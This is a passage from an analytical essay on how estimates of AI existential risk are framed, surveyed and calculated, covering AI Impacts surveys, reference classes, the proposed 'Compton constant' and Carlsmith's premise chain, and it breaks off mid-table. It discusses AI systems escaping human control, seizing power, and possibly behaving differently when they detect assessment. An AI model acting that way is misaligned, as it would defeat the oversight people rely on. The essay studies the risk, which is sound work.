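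Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord instead refer to the destruction of humanity's potential. Greaves shows that "potential" cannot simply mean the best future that is still possible. If a world dictatorship took over and rebels had a 1% chance of ever overthrowing it, the best possible future would be as good as before, yet people clearly worry about this sort of event. Defining potential as expected value handles the case better. If life under the dictatorship rates 5 and its overthrow would restore the full 100, the expected value is just under 6, and the takeover counts as a catastrophe for either value of α.

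On this way of counting, even human extinction isn't always a catastrophe. Greaves allows that if AI replaced humans and then created huge numbers of beings with good lives, the result need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, though many people would readily call it doom.

Suppose a researcher called Ana gives 1% to AI killing everyone this century, 5% to extinction or lasting disempowerment, and 15% to any event that destroys more than half of the future's expected value. These figures are consistent because she counts each outcome as including the one before. If a journalist asks for her P(doom), she could honestly give any of the three. If a colleague says "10%", his estimate is ten times hers if he means extinction, twice hers if he means extinction or lasting disempowerment, and two-thirds of hers if he means the broadest outcome.

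Some surveys avoid these puzzles by defining a catastrophe by its death toll, but they set different thresholds. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or about 830 million people, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The 10% estimate that NDTV reported used a much lower threshold of a million deaths, or large financial losses.

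The claim that "experts say 10%" appears to come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. The 10% applied to each risk separately: the experts judged that 18 of them each had a more than 10% probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. If each of the 18 had a probability of exactly 10% and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the experts' combined figure would probably be lower.

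People who agree on the outcome may still count different routes to it. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of trust in institutions build up and reinforce each other. These harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh thinks most discussion neglects this route, and Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event.

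Someone who gives 2% to a sudden takeover and 6% to a slow collapse will answer either 2% or 8%, depending on whether they think the question covers the slow collapse. A question about AI "causing" a catastrophe leaves this unclear, because a society weakened by AI might finally collapse from a drought or a war. A short deadline also gives the sudden takeover more weight, because a slow collapse could take decades and a ten-year forecast like Evan Hubinger's would leave most of it out.

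### What AI researchers answered

The most widely cited estimates come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading venues for AI research, about 20,000 people, and 15% replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

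AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

| Round | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | Even chance of full automation of labour by | Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment |
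|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

"High-level machine intelligence" means machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means the same for every occupation. Since an occupation consists of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should be possible no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers estimated in 2023 that full automation would come 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, and in 2024 that it would come 56 years after.

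AI Impacts puts most of its questions to a random part of the sample, so the gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations need not mean that individual researchers contradict themselves. But random groups from the same population should give similar dates for the same development, which suggests that the wording causes much of the difference. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expect people to have AI that does everything better than they can and then leave it unused for generations. AI Impacts doesn't know the reason for the gap either. Perhaps a question about whole occupations makes people think of hospitals, customers and licences, while a question about tasks makes them think of a machine in a laboratory.

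*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an AI Impacts reanalysis, found that journalists and others had reported the earlier of the two dates far more often than the later one. It combined both sets of answers into one estimate. Combining them hides a real inconsistency, but it stops writers from picking the date that suits their story.

Each researcher received one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The first asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second asked about the same outcome as a result of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added a 100-year limit to the first. In 2023 the median answers were 5%, 10% and 5% respectively.

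The question about catastrophe from losing control of AI got a higher estimate than the question about catastrophe from AI advances in general. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could end in catastrophe, so the narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one. Naming a cause probably raises the estimate by making the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have found the same mistake in many other predictions.

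In its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, AI Impacts takes the closeness of the medians as a sign that the finding is robust. That is fair for the estimate's rough size, since no version produced a median of 0.1% or 50%. But the medians could also be close because people without a settled view answer 5% or 10% whatever the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to the first version. The models may have learned that number from articles about surveys of this kind, so their agreement with the surveyed researchers is hardly independent support.

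By December 2024 the researchers' median for the first version had doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Medians can jump like this because people answer in round numbers. If 49 people in 100 say 10% and the others say 5%, the median is 5%, but it becomes 10% if two of the others switch to 10%. The spread is a better guide to the state of opinion than the median. Hanania gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, so about a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

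Nobody knows how much of the 10% is extinction. AI Impacts deliberately asked about a broader outcome, and it suspects that literal extinction is a small share of it, partly because some respondents wrote in about other disasters. A newspaper that reports "a 10% risk of extinction" is therefore describing a narrower outcome than the one respondents were asked about.

Open-ended questions give a different impression again. Portfolio mentions another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The results are compatible, because a person can think there is a 10% risk of catastrophe and still worry more about fake videos.

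Wording can also change answers about policy. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of respondents said that slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers may have become more worried between the two surveys, but the questions also differed. Someone who wants frontier development to slow down while the rest of AI speeds up could choose "faster" in the first survey and "slow" in the second.

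### Who did not reply

Low response rates are the usual objection to these surveys. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many researchers who see little danger had never opened the 2023 questionnaire. Suppose that 20% of the researchers who put the risk at 5% or more reply, but only 10% of those who put it lower. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, only a third of all the researchers hold that view, and the true median is below 5%. The overall response rate would be about 13%, close to the survey's actual rate, so a moderate difference in willingness to reply would be enough to change the result.

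AI Impacts has good evidence against the charge that worried people were overrepresented in its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and extinction first came up on the third page. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or not at all gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

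This evidence does less to rule out a different bias, in which people who find the subject silly ignore any survey about the future of AI. AI Impacts asked non-respondents in 2024 why they had declined. Only 12 answered, and two of them cited consequences they wanted to prevent, such as campaigns to slow AI down. The sample probably also includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

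Hundreds of researchers gave substantial probabilities in the surveys, which refutes the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. The surveys are much less reliable evidence of whether the typical researcher would say 2%, 5% or 10%.

### Percentages and odds

People may also give a different estimate when asked for it in a different form. In a survey of 912 college graduates that accompanied FRI's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

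A 1-in-15-million chance of extinction is 750,000 times lower than a 5% chance. The expected loss is about 550 lives at the lower estimate and 415 million at the higher one. Extinction would be one of the most urgent problems in the world if the higher estimate were right, but it would rank below many ordinary dangers if the lower one were.

The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. The examples could easily have pulled the answers down, because someone who has just read about lightning will look for a similarly small number. A list that began with Russian roulette, at 1 in 6, might have pulled them up. The experiment also doesn't show that the lower answer is better, but it does suggest that many of these people had no definite credence before they were asked for one.

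AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers say 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of 1%. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents answered well above 5%, and it is hard to believe they all meant something minuscule. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of the rest. If reflection exposed a mistake, one would expect their figures to be lower.

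These arguments are reasonable, but only an experiment with AI researchers could settle the matter. An FRI employee, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's experts and experienced forecasters less, because most of the experts already had views and the forecasters were used to probabilities. FRI later listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its next research topics in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. For now, a percentage from someone who has never considered the question deserves very little weight.

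### Questions that somebody can settle

A forecaster can avoid much of this confusion by using an operational definition, but what people can observe is often not what they care about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* treats this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance.

One question on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, is whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. To make this checkable, the question describes an exam in which a machine has to outscore at least two of three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. In 2024 the forecast stood at 96%. A reader who saw only the title would have thought that human-level AI was almost certain by 2040. Critics replied that a machine could pass the exam without having much effect on the world.

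The forecast was a sensible answer to the question as worded. A more demanding definition can bring a question's test closer to its title. Another Metaculus question, about the first general AI system, also requires the machine to pass for a human in a long conversation and to assemble a model car from its instructions. A system that did all of this would be closer to what people mean by AGI, but the question doesn't cover whether anyone could control it or whether it would want anything.

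Definitions of catastrophe have the same problem. FRI sets its threshold at the death of 10% of the world's population. Survivors could check that forecast, but the threshold also counts disasters from which humanity would recover. Defining catastrophe as the loss of most of the future's value is closer to the original worry, but nobody could confirm that the loss had happened. For example, people living under a world dictatorship could hardly prove that it was permanent.

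Some forecasters avoid this problem by predicting what experts will say later. FRI asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. FRI's report at first presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress, and FRI corrected it after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid, so the figure doesn't measure how likely rapid progress is.

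### With or without a response

Even when a catastrophe is perfectly defined, it can be unclear whether a forecaster's estimate assumes that people will try to prevent it. Suppose Ben thinks the risk is 30% if companies carry on as they are and 2% if governments impose strict controls, and he considers such controls 70% likely. His overall estimate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 2%, or 10.4%. Clara also says 10.4%, but she thinks controls would make no difference, so she lacks Ben's very strong reason to support them.

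If a politician heard Ben's estimate of 10.4% and decided it was too low to justify controls, Ben's estimate would rise to 30%. One of Hanania's readers makes the same point about optimistic forecasts in general. Some of these forecasts surely assume that governments will restrict AI, so it would be a mistake to cite them as a reason not to restrict it.

Speakers rarely say which kind of estimate they are giving. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who set no deadline in the interview it cites. It also lists 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly made his estimate conditional on no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams may be more worried than Irving, or he may expect regulation and have a lower overall estimate.

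The organisers of a debate at Harvard University added a condition to the AI Impacts question by inserting the word "unimpeded" in brackets. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The condition probably raised the answers, but it can't explain the whole difference. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and more than two years of progress in AI separated the surveys. Nobody can say how much the condition raised the answers without asking similar people both versions of the question.

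For an asteroid, "no mitigation" means that nobody tries to deflect it. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact in that case because the asteroid's orbit doesn't depend on what people think about it. The baseline is harder to define for AI because the companies that create the danger also do much of the work to reduce it, and some of that work is part of making the product. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways and easier to sell. If companies did none of this work, they would have little worth selling, and they might never earn the money to build anything more dangerous.

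A forecaster can choose a partial baseline. The study of 272 experts asked about "business as usual", which includes some mitigation, since companies were already testing their models in 2025. Experts also had to guess what would be usual in 2030. A more precise condition would name a policy, such as no new laws on AI after a certain date.

Even a precise condition, such as "if governments do not regulate AI", can be ambiguous. Suppose advanced AI is equally likely to turn out easy to control, and therefore harmless, or hard to control, with a 40% risk if it is unregulated. Suppose also that governments would probably notice the difference, and would leave easy AI unregulated 90% of the time but hard AI only 20% of the time. If we later learn that governments did not regulate AI, that is evidence that it was easy to control. The chance that it was hard is then 0.10 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about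 18%, and the risk is about 7%. But if someone made regulation impossible today, AI would still have an even chance of being hard to control, and the risk would be 20%.

Greaves's distinction between what an event brings about and what it is evidence for also applies here. "What is the risk if governments do not regulate AI?" can be read either way, so two people who agree on every number in this example could answer 7% and 20%. Someone deciding whether to block regulation needs the causal answer, 20%.

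## Estimates from past cases and physical calculation

A precisely worded question about AI risk still needs a numerical answer. For most dangers, people estimate the risk by counting past cases or calculating from known physical laws. Together the two methods give a good estimate for asteroid impacts, and people have tried to extend both to AI.

### Drivers and the Greek euro

An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of crashing by counting crashes among similar drivers, who form a reference class. If 500 of 10,000 drivers in the same city crashed last year, the insurer starts with a 5% chance that any one of them will crash next year. This assumes that next year will resemble last year and that nothing sets that driver apart from the others.

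But every driver belongs to many groups with different crash rates, and the difficulty of choosing which group to use is called the reference-class problem. Suppose 9% of the city's drivers under 25 crashed last year, but only 3% of its drivers with small cars did. A 22-year-old with a small car belongs to both groups, so her risk could be 3%, 5% or 9%. The insurer could count only young drivers with small cars, but narrower groups have fewer members, and the frequency in a very small group is mostly luck. The narrowest group contains only the driver herself, and nobody knows yet whether she will crash next year.

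In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is ever clearly correct and that analysts choose one by intuition. This hardly matters for car crashes, where they suggest that estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data. A 5% risk might then be estimated as 4% or 6%, which an insurer can tolerate.

Political events are harder to classify. In 2015 Greece came close to giving up the euro, which no country had done before. Philip Tetlock, in a passage that Narayanan and Kapoor quote, argues that the case was less unusual than it looked. A forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. Suppose 30% of debt negotiations collapse and 2% of countries leave a given agreement within a decade. The forecaster could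 start from either figure, although the first is 15 times the second.

Forced conversions, the narrowest of Tetlock's classes, have the further problem that estimating their frequency takes judgement. The economist Carmen Reinhart (2015), in *Lessons for Greece*, looked at conversions between 1982 and 2015 and thought that Greece might well leave the euro. But a list of conversions includes only countries that went through with one. To get a frequency, a forecaster also has to decide which other countries came close to converting and count those too.

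Estimates of the chance that Greece would leave the euro were far apart too. In Fortune's *Blame Europe's slack politicians for paving the path of a Grexit* (2015), a Berkeley economist admitted that he had once called the probability of any country leaving "vanishingly small". The Market Monetarist's *Hypermind prediction* reported that a prediction market, where people bet on future events, put the chance of Greece leaving that year at nearly 50%. Greece kept the euro, which fits the low estimate better. But an event with a 50% chance also fails to happen half the time, so we can't tell from one outcome which estimate was more reasonable.

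### Why the method works for asteroids

Scientists can estimate how often an asteroid would destroy a civilisation, even though nobody has ever seen it happen. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and found that impacts become rarer in a regular way as their energy increases. They can extend this pattern to impacts larger than any observed.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, impacts of a certain size happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in energy makes them five times rarer. An impact with 10,000 times the energy is four tenfold steps up, so it happens once every 5^4, or 625, years. An impact eight steps up happens about once every 390,000 years.

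This pattern does not show which impacts would be lethal, so scientists use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to calculate how large an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The estimated risk is the frequency of impacts above that threshold. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large impact, or about one in 10 million per century.

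The extrapolation is trustworthy because small and large asteroids follow the same laws of motion, which don't change from century to century. Without such laws, even a large collection of past cases can be nearly useless. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal shows this with more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years. Their death tolls follow a regular pattern much like the one for asteroids. Extending the pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a probability of 3 in a billion over the next 50 years, but he advises readers not to take that figure very seriously.

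The attacks on the list cover about three factors of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation has to cover another seven. The exponent, which determines how quickly larger attacks become rarer, also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period. Across seven factors of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of 10^(7 × 1.5), or roughly 30 billion. titotal thinks a similar exercise with deaths caused by AI would be even less useful. There have been too few such deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

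### Past cases proposed for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zachary Freitas-Groff made the most thorough attempt to find reference classes for AI. He collected groups of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might belong to and recorded how often they led to extinction or another serious failure. The table shows his figures for a fifty-year period. The averages give less weight to cases he found redundant or less convincing.

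| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that an invention causes human extinction, given that none has so far | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share of cars, drugs and meat with serious defects | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
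| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance of extinction from asteroids, supernovas, biological weapons and similar causes | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

He gives the most weight to newly capable species. This class quantifies the comparison between people and gorillas. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used an informal version of the comparison in a 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, pointing out that humans aren't the ones in the cages at a zoo.

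The estimate depends heavily on which species count as newly capable. About half of all species of megafauna, or very large animals, died out after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50%. But Freitas-Groff points out that other great apes are also intelligent, and that he knows of no other ape that has wiped out a species. Averaging over all eight great apes gives 50% divided by eight, or about 6%, and averaging over some 450 primates gives about 0.1%. He also cites Joseph Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

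The extinctions of megafauna took place over tens of thousands of years, so basing a fifty-year estimate for AI on them requires another judgement, about speed. Freitas-Groff assumes that AI would act faster than humans did and uses estimates of computing power to convert between the two periods.

For inventions, the difficulty is that humanity has survived all of them. The observed frequency of extinction is therefore zero, but a handful of survivals can't show that the next invention is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical correction that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record before counting. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

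0.5 / (n + 1)

With seven inventions this gives 6.3%, and with 81 it gives 0.6%, which are about the two ends of his range. The difference comes from whether one counts broad categories of invention or individual ones. From the same history, a historian who counts chemical weapons as one invention will therefore estimate a higher risk from the next invention than one who counts each gas separately.

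Other writers use past economic transformations as the reference class. If agriculture and industry are the only two examples, the same formula gives a risk of 0.5 / 3, or about 17%. Most of that comes from the half extinction that the formula adds to the historical count. Humanity's survival of both transformations is also weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be around to study them if either had killed everyone.

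Even the method of averaging makes a large difference. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. When Freitas-Groff combined all his classes, the ordinary average was about 4% and a version of the geometric mean was 0.03%. His overall range for human extinction by 2070 is 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He estimates that AGI would control between 5% and 60% of human resources, based partly on how much governments and corporations control today.

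Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach for AI. They discuss animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, and argue that none of these bears on whether people will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Those are the main things a forecaster needs to know. Factory accidents may show how often safety valves fail, but not whether an AI system would resist attempts to control it.

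Freitas-Groff concedes that people can play "reference-class tennis", with each side choosing the class that suits it. He answers that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. He treats the result as a prior, a credence that one holds before considering the specific arguments and then revises.

A prior determines how strong those arguments have to be. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 1 in 6 needs evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't, while someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 10,000 times as likely. So even a poor reference class is of some use, because if it gives a low prior, a few suggestive anecdotes can't justify an estimate of 50%.

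But this constraint is weak, because the two ends of the range differ by a factor of almost 1,700. Past cases alone don't support treating extinction as nearly certain or dismissing it as a one-in-a-billion chance, and most of the serious disagreement lies between those extremes. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that past cases can't justify a particular figure such as 10%, but they go too far in saying that the cases provide no information.

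*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the lack of objective probabilities is only a difference of degree from ordinary risk management. Engineers had good reason to warn against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, even though they had no large statistical trials either. But they did have damaged seals from earlier shuttle flights, and there is no partly failed superintelligence to examine in the same way.

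### The atmosphere and the Compton constant

Estimating a probability doesn't always require past cases. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, Sherlock Holmes knows that a jewel is inside one of six busts, and from that alone he can work out the chance of finding it in any one of them. If people understood advanced AI well enough, they might be able to calculate its risk in a similar way. In the 1940s, scientists made a similar kind of calculation to assess whether an atomic bomb could set fire to the atmosphere.

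Some physicists feared that the heat of an atomic explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to make more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere had burned. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the bomb project, called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk it. Several physicists found persuasive reasons to think the atmosphere couldn't ignite, and the first test went ahead in July 1945.

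The best-known version of the calculation is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller completed in August 1946. Alex Wellerstein writes on Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it isn't clear whether scientists used exactly this reasoning before the test, but that the earlier reasoning was probably similar.

The three physicists compared how fast heated air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy, because a nuclear fire can spread only if the gain is faster in each newly heated region. According to Idle Words, the reaction they feared most combines two nitrogen nuclei into magnesium and a smaller particle, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts. The main loss comes from very hot electrons, which radiate energy. Air is so transparent that this radiation escapes instead of keeping the region hot.

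Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists exaggerated the danger by assuming a reaction whenever two nuclei met. Even then, energy losses exceeded energy gains at every temperature they considered, although the margin shrank as the temperature rose. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

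In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood strengthened the conclusion, finding that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, they calculated that igniting the oceans would take a 20-million-megaton bomb and twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain.

In 2025 Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that AI companies make a comparable calculation. They defined the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after Compton, who said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the test after calculating odds of "slightly less" than one in three million, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. Tegmark argued that it isn't enough for companies to say they feel good about the risk.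 According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he calculated a probability of 90% and hopes that figures from several companies would create political pressure for safety.

The origin of Compton's number is unclear. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and doesn't give odds. A reader's comment on Nuclear Secrecy Blog, citing a book by the former defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg, puts the scientists' estimate at three in a million, nine times Compton's number. The physicists found a margin of safety, and the probability seems to have been somebody's judgement about how far to trust it. Tegmark is therefore asking AI companies for a probability, which the surviving calculation didn't produce.

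The physicists could find that margin because they knew which reaction to fear and how much energy it would release. Where they didn't know a reaction rate, they could use one that almost certainly overstated the danger. They also had an exact condition for disaster, that energy gains exceed energy losses. And their conclusions could not change how nitrogen would behave.

An AI company has no equivalent for any of these. No known law relates how a company trains a model to the goals the model ends up with, and nobody can set an upper limit on what a superintelligence could do. No test for "escapes human control" is as clear as comparing two rates of energy. A very capable system might also behave differently if it detected that people were assessing it.

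The closest attempts at such a calculation try to predict when AGI will arrive. Forecasters assume that AGI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and then estimate how much computation a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider both assumptions far more tenuous than those behind the asteroid estimate. Even a perfect answer would not settle Tegmark's question, because we cannot infer whether people can control a system from the amount of computation it needs.

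His proposal could still be useful if it made companies publish their assumptions for others to criticise. But two companies with different assumptions could report 1% and 90% without either making an arithmetic mistake. Nobody knows how to measure this quantity, although the name "constant" suggests a measured property of nature.

### When the argument may be wrong

Even the physicists' calculation could have contained a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a scientific report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated the risk only for the case where its argument is sound. If the argument has a hidden flaw, the risk could be much higher.

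Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with a sound argument or with an unsound one, so its total probability is

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of the second multiplied by the probability of the first given the second. Applying this to both terms gives

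P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and a 1% chance of the catastrophe if it is. The first term is about one in a billion, and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the scientists made a mistake, so calculating the one-in-a-billion figure more precisely would hardly change the total.

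Under the same assumptions about flaws, Compton's 1 in 3 million also becomes roughly 1 in 100,000. The effect is even greater for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

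Ord and colleagues think the chance of a flaw could well be higher than 1 in 1,000. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time.

A calculation can be wrong because of its arithmetic, its model or the underlying theory. A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4–8, because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but he worked before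 anyone knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

Sometimes the safety argument itself is flawed. Before an earlier collider opened near New York, physicists put the risk that it would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. They relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had never destroyed the planet. Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later pointed out that anyone who can make this observation must live on a planet that survived, so survival is weaker evidence than the physicists had thought. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion, but by then the collider had been running for five years on the basis of a flawed report.

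Scientists can reduce this kind of risk by finding several independent arguments. If three arguments for safety each have a 1% chance of failing, for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if the arguments share a premise, one error could defeat them all. Likewise, ten essays that predict doom from the same assumption about superintelligence provide little more evidence than one.

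Ord and colleagues concentrate on very small probabilities but note that doubt about an argument also lowers very high ones. The formula can lower moderate ones too if the argument is likely enough to be wrong. Imagine an argument that AI has a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. A reader thinks it has a 20% chance of being sound, and would put the risk at 1% if it isn't. The overall probability is then

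0.5 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.108

or about 11%. The reader thinks the argument is probably wrong but still ends up with a higher figure than Evan Hubinger's lower bound of 10%. The 1% also matters, because a bad argument for danger doesn't prove that AI is safe. If the reader put the remaining risk at 10%, the total would be 18%.

This correction is appropriate only if the original figure left out the chance that the argument is wrong. Hubinger's ">10%" was his personal credence, so he had presumably allowed for some doubt about his reasoning. If someone has already reduced 50% to 11% in this way and a reader applies the same discount again, the result is about 3%, which counts the same doubt twice. A reader should therefore find out whether a figure comes directly from an argument or is the speaker's opinion after weighing that argument.

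Narayanan and Kapoor's more basic objection is that no model can be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, or the risk that would remain if it were. A forecaster who follows the formula has to guess both numbers, so the result is also a guess, however careful the original calculation was. Ord and colleagues agree that an argument can't fully account for its own possible failure, because that would take a second argument about the first, which could also be mistaken.

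They reply that even rough guesses can improve on taking a report at face value. In their example, a risk of one in a billion becomes one in a million. Even with a 90% chance that their method was wrong and the report's figure should be used, the weighted average of the two results would be about one in 10 million, still 100 times the original figure.

This is a good defence for a report that calculates a tiny risk. The history of science gives a rough idea of how often such calculations go wrong, and almost any plausible rate is far above one in a billion. The formula is still valid for AI, but nobody has a record of how often similar arguments have failed, so the 20% in the example is only another credence. Someone who gave the argument a 5% chance of being sound would estimate the risk at about 3%, and someone who gave it 60% would estimate the risk at about 30%.

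## Estimates built from a chain of premises

When nobody can count past cases or calculate a risk from physical laws, a forecaster can split the catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. This method, called decomposition, still depends on judgement, but a reader who disagrees with the result can find the step they dispute and substitute their own estimate.

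The best-known decomposition for AI is in the report where Carlsmith set out his three conditions of advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He first released it in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk.

### Six steps to a catastrophe by 2070

Carlsmith asks how likely it is that AI systems will escape human control and permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gives six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

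| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build AI systems that meet his three conditions, at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
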